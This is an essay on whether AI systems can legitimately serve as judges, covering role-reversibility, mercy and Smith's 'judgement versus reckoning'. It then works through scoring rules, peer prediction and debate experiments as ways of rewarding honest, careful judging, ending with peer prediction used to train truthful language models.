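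They wanted an argument that would survive progress in AI. People often defend human judges by saying that experience and intuition catch errors that machines miss. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson find this plausible for now, but expect it to grow weaker as the technology improves. Their own argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In a democracy, judging people should be a form of self-rule.
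2. Judging is self-rule only if the judge and the judged could change places.
3. A machine can't take the defendant's place.
4. So when a machine judges people, they are not ruling themselves, however accurate the machine is.

In a 2019 Jotwell review of the article, the legal scholar Frank Pasquale quotes what the judge and the defendant should each be able to say. For the judge, it is that "we" chose to impose these limits on ourselves and someone else happens to be answering to them today, while for the defendant it is that "we" run this process ourselves, though someone else happens to be running it today.

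The second premise therefore applies to both the person judging and the person judged, and Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury. A juror in a murder trial is hardly affected by the verdict, but could one day stand trial before a similar jury, and the defendant could have been called to serve on one. They don't claim that juries arose for this reason, but they think it is one of the best reasons to keep them.

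The third premise is partly about law, which legislators could change. Pasquale thinks changing the law wouldn't be enough, because a machine feels no regret, and no dismay at losing its liberty or assets, and so can't truly suffer punishment. It might also be unclear who should stand trial. *What is it like to be a Judge*, a preprint on AI and judicial authority, points out that developers may retrain or replace a model before an appeal against its decision is heard.

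Brennan-Marquez and Henderson still leave the door open. They say the legal system will be ready for robot judges once it has robot defendants. That would satisfy only half of the second premise, though. If robots did all the judging, human defendants could no longer say that they might have been the judge, so people would have to go on judging as well, perhaps on mixed juries. (When AI models grade one another, the roles are already reversible, but nobody thinks of a leaderboard as self-rule.)

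Pasquale writes that Brennan-Marquez and Henderson consider role-reversibility intrinsically valuable, meaning that it would be worth having even if it did not improve accuracy. They offer a reason to keep people in charge of certain kinds of judgement, but a strong enough opposing reason could outweigh it.

### A king, an arbitrator and a rich judge

An absolute monarch who hears cases may be wise and kind, and knows what pain and confinement are like, but no court can try the monarch and no subject could have been the judge instead. The second premise explains what is wrong with this arrangement even when every verdict is correct. It also shows that being human is not enough to qualify someone as a judge.

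A presidential pardon lets one powerful person override a court's decision, much as a monarch could. *In Defense of Pardons* (Henderson, 2025) questions why a single member of the elite should supplant the will of the people, but still defends pardons. Henderson argues that American criminal justice is far from role-reversible, so it needs pardons as a source of mercy. Even a properly role-reversible system might need them, because people are prone to anger. So at least one of the argument's originators is willing to give up some role-reversibility for something else.

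A foreign arbitrator is a harder case. Suppose a Kenyan coffee exporter and a Danish importer ask a lawyer in Singapore to settle a dispute. The lawyer will never trade coffee and may never be a party to any arbitration, yet few people would call the award illegitimate, because both companies chose the arbitrator. Their consent seems to provide self-rule even if the lawyer could never trade places with them, so the second premise can't be true of all judging. The premise is more plausible for courts that people can't opt out of, such as criminal courts. But if the argument applies only to those courts, it gives the two companies no reason to avoid an AI arbitrator.

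A colonial judge is also an outsider, but one the local people did not choose. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, uses colonial courts to answer Ian Kerr and Carissima Mathen, who had argued that only members of a community are capable of judging it. Colonial judges were plainly capable of judging, but they lacked a good claim to the job. The second premise helps to explain why, since the people they judged could never have judged them.

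A wealthy judge who sentences a man for stealing food is subject to the same law against theft, but will never be hungry enough to break it. If formal liability is enough, a legislature could meet the requirement by declaring AI systems liable to prosecution, even if nothing could be done to them. But if the judge must have a realistic chance of being put on trial, many human judges don't qualify.

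Brennan-Marquez and Henderson ask for a "meaningful sense" in which the roles could be reversed, which leaves room for a standard between these two. A reasonable one might be that the law applies to the judge and that the judge could suffer what it imposes. The wealthy judge would meet this standard, but a current AI system would not. The standard can't require that the judge could face the same charge. Women were not subject to the draft during the Vietnam War, but that was not a good reason to keep them off juries in draft-evasion trials.

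Role-reversibility also comes in degrees. A jury drawn at random from the public has more of it than a bench of wealthy lawyers, so replacing the lawyers with machines would lose less of it than replacing the jury.

### Whether an AI judge could serve the same ends

In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) disputes the second premise. He accepts that democracy needs role-reversibility when the judges are human. But he regards it as a formal ideal that serves substantive ends, and thinks AI judges might achieve those ends without it.

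For example, officials who never have to pay speeding fines may set them cruelly high, and making the officials liable restrains them. An AI judge doesn't drive, so it gains nothing by exempting itself and may not need the same restraint. The citizens who decide the size of the fines would still have to pay them, which gives them a reason to be moderate.

Sparks and Jayaram argue in *Rule by Automation* (2022) that automated decisions can make people freer and more equal. They draw on theories that define freedom and equality as the absence of domination and hierarchy. An official with discretion can favour friends and humiliate enemies, and automation removes that discretion. On this view, a defendant might reasonably prefer a machine judge because they wouldn't have to win its favour.

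But somebody has to build the machine and keep it up to date. Pasquale imagines a defendant wondering who programmed the judge and what they were paid. If a few engineers can change how the machine treats everybody else, the hierarchy still exists, but outside the courtroom. Voters could supervise those engineers, but by self-rule Brennan-Marquez and Henderson mean carrying out the process, not just supervising it.

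To choose between the two positions, we can imagine a hereditary class of judges who are immune from the law but never cruel or wrong. Anybody who still objects to them values role-reversibility for its own sake, as Brennan-Marquez and Henderson do, while anybody who objects only because real judges would soon abuse such immunity is closer to Ebrahimi Afrouzi. I suspect most people would still object. But they might not object to a flawless machine in the same way, because a hereditary judge's immunity is a privilege denied to other people, while the machine's is more like that of a stone, which can't be punished.

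### Mercy

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) strengthened their case in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, published on the same day as Ebrahimi Afrouzi's article. They argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that machines can't provide it even in principle. If they are right, there is at least one substantive end that AI judges can't achieve, so Ebrahimi Afrouzi's way of rejecting the second premise fails. But they have also moved some way towards his position, because a principle that we value for leading to mercy is valuable for its results, even if it also has intrinsic value.

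Mercy differs from justice because nobody deserves it. *Mercy in Context*, a *Texas Law Review* article, explains the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's view that a merciful judge considers an offender's whole life, as a reader follows a character in a novel. For example, a judge who could fairly sentence someone to three years for robbery might impose two after learning how they grew up.

One reason to think mercy can't be automated is that a rule would turn it into an entitlement. If a program takes a year off the sentence of every robber with a certain kind of childhood, those robbers are entitled to the reduction, and one who doesn't receive it can appeal. The leniency is then part of justice, not mercy. A program could instead reduce sentences at random, but a lottery isn't merciful either. Mercy seems to require a judge who responds to the offender as a person, and that may be easier for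 a judge who could have been on trial themselves.

This is less of an obstacle for a language model than for a program with fixed rules. A model can read a life story and recommend leniency even if nobody has written a rule that covers it. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez would presumably reply that the story doesn't move the model. If so, their argument depends on what happens inside a judge, not on the sentences the judge imposes. Brennan-Marquez has since put the point less strongly. UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which describes a lecture he gave that February, says only that mercy will be "far harder to automate".

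Mercy is also only loosely linked to whether the judge and the accused could change places. Kings pardoned people for centuries although no subject could try them, and Henderson's defence of pardons relies on mercy from above. Being in a similar position to the accused can even make people harsher. In Kaplan and Krupa's experiment, students may have been more willing to convict someone accused of cheating because they had sat the same exam.

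Some philosophers don't want judges to be merciful. Kant thought that showing mercy to offenders was, with narrow exceptions, the highest injustice, as Tasioulas recounts in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2024). Tasioulas himself defends a strong role for mercy in court, but even people who agree with him may want someone other than the judge to grant it. A Cato Institute article reports that Judge Sullivan, an American judge, cited the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone's view that clemency was a job for the executive. The article itself argues for leaving it to juries. A legal system can therefore need mercy without needing it from every judge. For example, a country could let an AI system set the sentence and let a panel of citizens reduce it.

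### Judging and caring

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith made a stronger claim in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, that a system which doesn't care what is true can't judge at all, whether or not anybody could put it on trial. He took the idea partly from the philosopher John Haugeland, who said that the trouble with computers is that they "don't give a damn".

Smith distinguished judgement from reckoning, his word for the calculation that computers excel at. *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quotes his definition of judgement as dispassionate deliberation, "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". By "dispassionate" he meant fair and open-minded, so a judge who cares in his sense does not take sides.

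According to Smith, to judge that the boiler is failing, you have to take your thoughts to be about an actual boiler, which may not be as the file describes it, and treat any mismatch as a mistake you should correct. You can do that only if whether you are right matters to you. On this view, nothing matters to a computer, so it can process the file and print "failing" without having judged anything.

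Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith* explains giving a damn as having "skin in the game", which makes it sound like a stake in being right. But someone can have that stake without caring about the thing they are judging. If the engineers checked the wrong boiler by mistake, an inspector who cared only about the £500 would be delighted to be paid for a wrong verdict, while one who cared about the boiler would tell them about the mistake.

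The best objection is that a defendant has no use for the judge's feelings. Tasioulas describes two legal scholars who hold this view. Eugene Volokh would in principle accept AI judges whose written judgements persuade a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as those of human judges. Richard Susskind thinks it is a fallacy to assume that a machine must copy how people work to do their work. If an indifferent machine and a devoted judge would reach the same verdict in every case, it is hard to say what the devotion adds. Some jurors are bored and want to go home, but their votes still send people to prison, and the law doesn't treat those jurors as having failed to judge. Reviewing Smith's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, Elliott Hauser similarly wishes Smith had said more about people, such as racists, who lack what he calls judgement.

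Smith could answer that a judge's indifference will eventually show in its verdicts. He feared that people would rely on reckoning in situations that call for judgement. Hauser illustrates the kind of mistake Smith had in mind with the example of an early AI program that might suggest boiling an infected kidney, which would cure the infection but kill the patient. Smith's answer would be a prediction about the quality of verdicts, so evidence of how well AI judges perform could support or weaken it.

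But Smith's main claim is about what counts as judgement. Mitchell, who agrees with him, classes gold medals in mathematics competitions, complex computer code and fluent conversation as reckoning. If those achievements don't turn reckoning into judgement, no benchmark score will. Evidence about accuracy then can't refute the claim, but the claim also gives a defendant less reason to worry, because an AI system that only reckons might still be the safest thing to have in the courtroom.

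### What accuracy and rewards can't settle

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument is about legitimacy, meaning a judge's right to decide, and none of its premises is about accuracy. Similarly, if a pollster could predict an election perfectly, installing the predicted winner without a vote would produce the same government, but the voters would not have chosen it.

Evidence on accuracy still matters to what a country should do. Suppose that of every 1,000 innocent people who stand trial, juries would convict 30 and an AI judge would convict 5. Keeping the juries would send 25 more innocent people to prison. Someone who thinks role-reversibility is absolute has to accept that, but someone who thinks it is one value among several can choose the AI judge to spare those 25 people and still believe the country lost something by giving up juries.

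In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka raises another objection, even assuming the machine is as accurate as a person. She argues that judges, doctors and citizens have obligations that come with their roles, and that handing their decisions to AI risks degrading both the people the decisions are about and the people who should have made them. Her argument doesn't require that the decision-maker could end up in the other person's position, so it would also cover a doctor who will never have the patient's disease.

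Ebrahimi Afrouzi also opposes AI judges, despite his reply to Brennan-Marquez and Henderson. In his 2024 paper he imagines a "syntax monster" that predicts, word for word, what a human judge would write, using only patterns in other texts. In his example, the monster orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the true answer is that those words were likely to come next, which gives him no reason to pay. The monster can print excellent legal reasons, but it did not base its decision on them. Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that AI judges are in the same position because they work by correlation, and that better data would only improve their predictions.

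His argument has two weak points. One is that juries give no reasons, which he admits is a powerful objection. The other is his assumption that a system built on correlations can't also be following a rule. He says a human judge's reasoning is more than the activity of neurons, and a critic could likewise say a model's reasoning is more than its statistics. He replies that computation, unlike thought, reduces to the processes beneath it, but the critic would deny that.

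Rewards don't answer any of these objections. A developer could give an AI judge a point for each correct verdict and take one away for each mistake. This might make the judge more accurate, but a court still couldn't try it, and a defendant still couldn't have sat in its place. Jurors who faced attaint could go to prison for a false verdict, but they were the defendant's equals because they could have been in the same lawsuit, not because they could be punished. Rewards would at most make the system care about the points, and if Smith is right that nothing matters to it, it wouldn't care about those either.

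Adding a person to the process looks more promising, because the human arbitrator who signs an award drafted by the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator could one day be a party to a dispute. But Pasquale objects to people playing "mere functionary roles" in an automated court, and cites the American rule that whoever hears a case must decide it. Ebrahimi Afrouzi adds that a reviewer who decides the case afresh makes the AI judge redundant, while one who is tired or overworked will be tempted to approve whatever it wrote. A reviewer who does so is signing a verdict that the machine decided.

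## How a scoring rule rewards honesty and effort

Rewards may make a judge honest and careful, even though they can't make the judge someone who could stand trial. The inspector in the boiler case earns £500 if the verdict matches what the engineers later find. An inspector who sees a 51% chance that the boiler is failing therefore gives the same verdict as one who is 99% sure. A residents' association about to spend £60,000 may want to know how sure the inspector is, so it could ask for a probability instead of a yes or no. It would then have to decide how to pay the inspector for that probability.

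### Paying for confidence

Paying inspectors in proportion to their confidence in the right answer encourages them to overstate it. At £5 per percentage point, an inspector who reports a 70% chance that the boiler is failing earns £350 if it is and £150 if it isn't. If the inspector really believes 70%, this report earns £290 on average. Claiming to be certain would earn £500 with probability 0.7 and nothing otherwise, an average of £350. Anyone who leans even slightly towards one answer therefore does best by claiming to be sure of it. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) note in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that linear scores like this one encourage exaggeration despite their intuitive appeal.

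A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and the actual outcome into a score. The rule is proper if judges expect to do best by stating what they believe, and strictly proper if they expect to do worse with any other report. The inspector's £500 bonus is proper but not strictly proper. Someone who thinks the probability is 70% has no reason to say 30%, but expects to do no worse by saying 99%.

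The best-known strictly proper rule is the Brier score, which dates from 1950 and comes from weather forecasting. Most recent work treats scores as penalties, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), so lower is better. The Brier penalty is the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a judge believes the probability is *q* and reports *p*, the expected penalty is

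*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*².

Multiplying this out gives *p*² − 2*pq* + *q*, which we can rearrange as

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The second term depends only on the judge's belief, so the report can't change it. The first term is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise, so an honest report has the smallest expected penalty. An inspector who believes the probability is 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for reporting 50% and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

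The logarithmic score, which Gneiting and Raftery trace to Good (1952), is also strictly proper. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the judge gave to what happened. The two scores differ most when a judge is confidently wrong.

| Probability given to what happened | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty (base 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 3.32 |
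| 1% | 0.98 | 6.64 |
| 0% | 1 | Infinite |

If something happens that a judge had ruled out completely, the Brier score rates that judge only slightly worse than one who gave it a 1% chance. The logarithmic score imposes an infinite penalty, treating the mistake as "an unforgivable sin", in the words of *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023). That may suit a court that wants nobody to claim certainty, but the penalty could not be collected as a fine.

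### Whether people report honestly

The Brier score does little to deter small lies, because reporting a probability 10 percentage points away from what the judge believes adds only 0.1², or 0.01, to the expected penalty.

In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested whether showing people how a scoring rule rewards each report affects their honesty. They told students the probability that a computer had picked a red urn instead of a blue one, then asked them to report that probability. The score determined the student's chance of winning $8, a design that should make honesty best even for people who dislike risk. They told all the students that honest reports would maximise this chance. Students who also saw how each report would change their chances gave a false report 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for those who didn't.

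The students who saw the numbers tended to move their reports towards 50%. For a student who knows there is an 80% chance that the urn is red, reporting 70% instead of 80% raises the chance of winning from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue, and lowers it only from 96% to 91% if the urn is red. The overall chance of winning falls from 84% to 83%. Some students may have accepted this small loss for a better chance if the urn was blue, and others may have failed to combine the two chances correctly. When students had a calculator that combined them, their reports no longer tended towards 50%, although many were still false. An organiser may therefore get more honest probabilities by telling judges that honesty gives them the best chance of winning than by showing them the exact chances.

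Competition distorts reports in the other direction. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) considers two forecasters who give an event an 80% and a 90% chance, when only the better score wins a prize. If both are honest, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, and so sees a 20% chance of winning. Reporting more than 90% would raise that chance to 80%, because the first forecaster would then win if the event happens. So a proper score no longer guarantees that honesty is the best strategy once judges care about their rank instead of the score itself. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results said he had modelled his rivals' likely entries as well as the games. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can always make honesty strictly best, and propose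 a lottery in which better scores bring a better chance of winning.

### Paying for study

A judge can honestly report 50% without looking at any evidence. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) makes the general point that any proper score rewards reporting a belief honestly, but not every proper score makes it worthwhile to gather evidence first.

In the earlier example, the two verdicts look equally likely and studying raises a judge's accuracy to 80%. A judge who doesn't study reports 50% and receives a Brier penalty of 0.25. A judge who studies reports 80% for whichever verdict the evidence supports, and expects a penalty of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8², or 0.16. Studying therefore lowers the expected penalty by 0.09. If studying takes 1 unit of effort, the organiser must multiply the score by more than 1 ÷ 0.09, or about 11.1, to make it worthwhile.

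The organiser can score each judge's report separately, so the reward for studying is the same on a panel of any size, whereas a shared stake gives each judge less reason to study as the panel grows. Suppose each inspector earns £500 minus £500 times the Brier penalty. Studying is then worth £45 to each inspector, however many there are. When eleven inspectors each earned £500 for a correct majority verdict, studying was worth about £4 to each.

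But £45 is much less than the £150 that studying is worth to an inspector who works alone for the simple £500 bonus. The Brier score pays £375 to an inspector who reports 50% without reading the service records, which leaves little to reward one who reads them. The organiser could subtract £375 from every payment, but then an inspector who was badly wrong would have to pay.

In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) looked for the proper score that best rewards studying when payments must stay within fixed limits. In their model, a judge either studies or doesn't, and the best rule is the one under which studying raises the expected score most. That rule pays according to whether the judge's belief ends up above or below its starting point. When both verdicts start out equally likely, it is the same as the £500 bonus for a correct verdict.

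The rules have different effects when one verdict is more likely from the start. Suppose only 10% of the boilers that reach the inspector are failing, and studying a boiler still gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not it is failing.

| Payment rule, up to £500 | Value of studying if 50% of boilers are failing | Value of studying if 10% are failing |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for a correct verdict | £150 | £0 |
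| Brier score | £45 | £8 |
| Li and colleagues' best rule | £150 | £30 |

In the last column, the simple bonus gives the inspector no reason to look, because even a bad inspection result raises the chance of failure only to 31% and the inspector would still call the boiler sound. Under the best rule, the inspector says whether the chance of failure is above or below 10%. Saying "above" earns £500 if the boiler is failing, saying "below" earns about £56 if it is sound, and a wrong answer earns nothing. An inspector who hasn't looked expects to earn £50 with either answer, while one who has looked expects £80.

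To use this rule, the organiser needs to know only the starting probability, and nothing else about the evidence. If the organiser doesn't know it, the Brier score is a reasonable fallback. Li and colleagues prove that no other rule improves on the Brier score's worst case by more than a factor of 32, though this is a loose guarantee.

The simple bonus also does little to encourage further study. Suppose a boiler is equally likely to be failing or sound, and the inspector finds signs of failure that raise the probability of failure to 80%. A second, independent inspection of the same quality would either raise it to 94% or lower it to 50%. Neither result would give the inspector a reason to change the verdict, so the second inspection adds nothing to the inspector's expected pay under the simple bonus, compared with about £21 under the Brier score.

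Li and colleagues were thinking of classrooms where students mark one another's work and earn credit for predicting the teacher's marks. Suppose there are ten criteria, each equally likely to be met or not, and careful reading has a one in ten chance of showing whether any given one is met. If credit depends on the average across all ten, reading raises a student's expected credit only from 50% to 55%. If students can choose one criterion after reading and receive credit for that alone, reading raises it from 50% to about 83%, because there is a 65% chance of finding at least one certain answer. But a student who finds one can then stop reading. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022) studies people who can work on each part of a task separately. One of the simple rules it recommends gives the full reward if the reports pass a threshold and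 nothing if they don't.

### Putting weight on the mistakes that matter

If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a juror should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. The Brier score does not take this threshold into account. Suppose a juror believes the probability of guilt is 85% but reports 97%. This exaggeration could lead to the conviction of a defendant who should be acquitted, but it raises the expected penalty by only 0.014. Reporting 30% when the juror believes 50% raises the penalty by 0.04, almost three times as much, although the defendant should be acquitted at either probability.

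A different proper score can correct this. Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2023), in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, describe a penalty built around a single threshold *t*. For a criminal trial, it would be

- 2*t* if the report is above *t* and the defendant is innocent;
- 2(1 − *t*) if the report is at or below *t* and the defendant is guilty;
- 0 otherwise.

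When *t* is 10/11, the penalties are 1.82 and 0.18, the same ten-to-one ratio as the harms. When *t* is 0.5, the penalties are equal, as they are under the inspector's £500 bonus.

Apart from some technical exceptions, every proper score is a weighted average of these single-threshold penalties. Loveday and colleagues credit this result partly to Schervish (1989). The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight. The logarithmic score gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, so 10/11 counts three times as much as 0.5, and 0.99 counts about 25 times as much. A court could instead choose a score that puts most of its weight near 10/11 and a little on every other threshold. The small weight on the other thresholds would keep the score strictly proper.

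Which judge looks better can depend on the weights. At the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, where Loveday and colleagues work, forecasters adjust automated estimates of the chance of a thunderstorm. They often kept their figures just below 30% to match a warning category. The adjusted forecasts were worse than the automated ones for people who act when the chance passes some threshold between 22% and 29%, but as good or better at other thresholds.

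Concentrating the score on one threshold weakens the incentive to examine evidence. A juror who starts out 50% confident of guilt and can examine only one piece of 80% reliable evidence cannot get past the 91% threshold, so the score gives the juror no reason to look. Two such pieces that both point to guilt would raise that confidence to 94%. The score therefore rewards only study that could change the verdict. This is reasonable for a lone juror, but it may discourage someone whose evidence would matter when combined with other people's.

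*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that the right way to combine a panel's probabilities depends on where they came from. Suppose two jurors both start at 50% and end at 80%. If they examined independent pieces of evidence, the panel should multiply their odds of 4 to 1, which gives 16 to 1, or 94%. If they read the same document, the second report adds nothing and the answer stays at 80%. With a conviction threshold of 91%, the panel should convict in the first case and acquit in the second, even though both jurors reported 80% each time.

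### Scoring the judges of a debate

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used a scoring rule with human judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The judges answered hard questions about short stories they hadn't read. In debates, two people who had read the story argued for opposite answers and could show the judge short quotations. In "consultancies", a single person argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. After each round, the judge stated a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue.

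The judge's score was

log₂(*p*) − 0.05 × *t*,

where *p* is the final probability for the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The score is never positive, and higher is better. A display showed judges what they would score if either answer proved correct. But the score did not affect their pay, which was hourly. It only determined their place on a leaderboard, which ranked them by their average.

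Judges were right in 84% of the debates between people, with an average score of −0.89, and in 74% of the consultancies with people, with an average score of −1.24. A judge who reported 50% at the start and stopped would have scored −1, so the consultancy judges did worse than if they had admitted ignorance, even though they were usually right. The penalty for extra rounds explains most of the shortfall. Misplaced confidence explains much of the rest, since a judge who reported 74% every time and was right 74% of the time would average −0.83 before that penalty.

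Judges in debates were also overconfident when they were at least 95% sure, since they were right only 88% of the time. Reporting 99% in those cases, instead of 88%, would lower a judge's score by 0.28 points on average, as much as five or six extra rounds would. The leaderboard may have encouraged such extreme reports, because ranking rewards them. But it doesn't explain why judges in human debates tended to be underconfident below 90%, and a lucky gamble is less likely to win a ranking based on an average over many debates than a contest over one event.

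The score doesn't seem to have made judges careful enough. In 25% of the debates that judges got wrong, they had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. In 38% they had missed a clear argument from the honest debater. The penalty of 0.05 was so small that a judge who was 90% sure should have continued for a gain of just two percentage points. Michael and colleagues suggest that the time and effort of another round, which they hadn't allowed for, also discouraged judges from continuing. In terms of the effort condition, *C* was larger than assumed, and *S* was only a place on a leaderboard.

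The difference between 84% and 74% is evidence for debate. It doesn't show whether scoring made the judges more careful, because all of them were scored.

### The kind of stake a score provides

A scoring rule gives a judge a stake in being right. The main difference from the resident's stake in the boiler verdict is who sets the terms. For a resident who decides alone, the losses from the two possible mistakes already work like a single-threshold score with a threshold of 0.375, but the building's rule sets the threshold at 0.5. An organiser who pays outsiders can set the score's threshold at 0.5 too, and pay each person for their own report instead of the majority's.

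But a score doesn't make the outsider live under the verdict. The inspector from another town will never be cold in one of the flats, and can earn the full payment even if the landlord ignores the order. Nor does a score provide accountability, since the inspector never has to explain the number to anyone. (An AI judge has no use for £500 either, although its developers can train it on the same scores.)

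A scoring rule also doesn't remove a judge's other stakes in the verdict. Suppose the landlord sat on the panel and believed there was a 90% chance that the boiler was failing. Reporting 0% would reduce the landlord's expected payment under the £500 Brier rule by £405, but replacing the boiler would cost the landlord £30,000. The proof that honesty is best assumes that the judge cares only about the score, so an organiser still has to exclude people with a large stake in the result.

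Finally, a scoring rule counts a verdict as right if it matches the answer key, even when the key is wrong. Michael and colleagues told judges to work out which answer the question writer had marked as correct, and 13% of the wrong verdicts in debates involved a faulty question or answer. Under attaint, a jury's verdict was checked against the opinion of a larger jury. Engineers can open up a boiler to check a judgment about it, but a criminal court rarely gets an independent record of whether the defendant was guilty.

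## Rewarding judges when nobody knows the right answer, or the verdict changes it

Sometimes a DNA test or a confession settles whether a defendant was guilty. In most trials, though, the jury's verdict is the best record there will ever be, and scoring jurors against their own verdict would mark them all correct.

Questions of value have no known answer to check a verdict against. If a citizens' forum votes to close a road through a rainforest, engineers can check its traffic forecasts, but no measurement will show whether the forest was worth the longer drive.

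A court can find out whether a bail decision was wrong only if it releases the defendant. If the defendant then commits a crime, the mistake is visible. A defendant who is jailed has no chance to show that he would have stayed out of trouble and turned up for trial. Suppose a magistrate releases 60 of 100 defendants, and 6 of them get into trouble. The magistrate was wrong about 10% of those released, but could have been wrong about any number of the 40 jailed, from none to all. If a court ranked magistrates by their visible mistakes, one who jailed everybody would rank best.

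### Paying jurors to agree

An organiser who can't check a juror's report against the truth can still compare it with another juror's. Economists call this peer prediction. The obvious version, which pays people for agreeing, fails.

Suppose two jurors hear the same trial separately, and each earns £100 if their verdicts match. Guilt and innocence look equally likely at the outset, and the evidence leads each juror to the right verdict 80% of the time. If both vote honestly, they are both right in 64% of trials and both wrong in 4%, so they are paid in 68% of trials. If both always say "guilty" regardless of the evidence, they are paid every time.

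Paying for agreement can also tempt people to lie when they have no such pact. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser use the example of a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one satisfies 85% of customers and a bad one satisfies 45%. A dissatisfied customer should conclude that the product is probably bad, but there is still a 54% chance that the next customer will be satisfied. A dissatisfied customer who is paid for agreeing with the next one would therefore hide the bad experience.

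### Scoring a report by what it predicts

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed scoring the prediction that a report implies. Their method has three steps:

1. A customer reports whether the product was satisfactory.
2. The organiser calculates what this implies about another customer's report. After a good report, the chance that the other customer is satisfied is 71%, and after a bad report it is 54%.
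3. The organiser compares that probability with the other customer's actual report, using a proper scoring rule.

A dissatisfied customer believes the figure is 54%. If they report honestly, the organiser uses that figure, and the expected penalty under the Brier score is 0.249. If they pretend to be satisfied, the organiser uses 71% instead, and the expected penalty rises to 0.280. The customer doesn't have to calculate any of this, but does have to trust the organiser to calculate it correctly.

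The organiser can multiply the scores to make effort worthwhile, but another person's report is a noisier check than an answer key. In the jury example, studying lowers a juror's expected Brier penalty by 0.09 when the organiser knows the truth. When the organiser has only the other juror's report, it lowers the penalty by about 0.03, so the same effort costs almost three times as much to buy. (Both figures assume that jurors who haven't studied can say so.)

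The method also requires the organiser to know how common good products are and how often good and bad ones satisfy people. The customers must share those beliefs and have no other clues about what the next person will say. Miller and colleagues give the example of an employee who knows the boss's opinion and reports it instead of their own, a problem they take from Canice Prendergast's work on "yes men".

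The biggest weakness is that honesty is the best strategy only if the other person is honest too. In the jury example, a report of "guilty" implies a 68% chance that the other juror will say "guilty". Two honest jurors each expect a penalty of 0.218. If they agree to always say "guilty", each receives a penalty of only 0.102, so they still do better by colluding than by judging honestly.

Miller and colleagues suggest choosing which people's reports to compare only after all the reports are in, which makes collusion harder to arrange. They also suggest funding each person's payment from the others' payments, so that a group can't all earn more by colluding. But jurors who always said "guilty" would still save themselves the effort of listening.

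### Answers that are more common than people expect

With the Bayesian truth serum, the organiser doesn't need to know all those probabilities. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, has people give their own answer and predict how others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted.

Kleros' *Uncommon answers*, a blog post by an online court, illustrates the idea with the capital of Pennsylvania. People who know that it is Harrisburg expect many others to say Philadelphia, while people who believe it is Philadelphia expect nearly everybody to agree with them. Suppose 45% say Harrisburg, but the average prediction was 35%. The score for that answer is

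log₂(0.45 / 0.35) = 0.36,

while Philadelphia scores log₂(0.55 / 0.65), or −0.24. (Prelec's formula uses a geometric average of the predictions.) People receive a separate score for the accuracy of their predictions.

This can make honesty the best strategy even for someone who knows they are in a minority. People tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. A juror with an unusual view will therefore expect it to be somewhat more common than the other jurors predict, and answers that are more common than predicted score well.

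Prelec's proof assumes a large group whose members start with the same beliefs and draw the same conclusions from any given opinion. A jury has only twelve members, and they may have grown up with very different ideas about the police. The method also rewards sincerity rather than truth. It can therefore be used for questions of value, where a sincere opinion may be the most an organiser can hope for, but jurors who all share a prejudice lose nothing by reporting it.

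Collusion is a problem here too. In a later version of the truth serum, which compares people in pairs, people earn more for matching a partner's answer if the partner predicted that few people would give it. Kleros describes two colluding voters who expect 33% of honest voters to choose an answer. They both choose it but predict that only 10% of voters will. If the system happens to pair them, each earns 10 points for the match instead of 3.

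### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to train and evaluate language models without an answer key. Several models answer the same question. A separate and often much smaller model, which they call the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer, first on its own and then after reading another model's answer. The answer that the expert read earns

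log(probability after reading) − log(probability before reading).

If reading one model's answer raises the probability the expert gives to another model's answer from 20% to 40%, the first answer's score is the logarithm of 2. An informative answer should score well because it helps the expert predict what the other models will say, including their mistakes.

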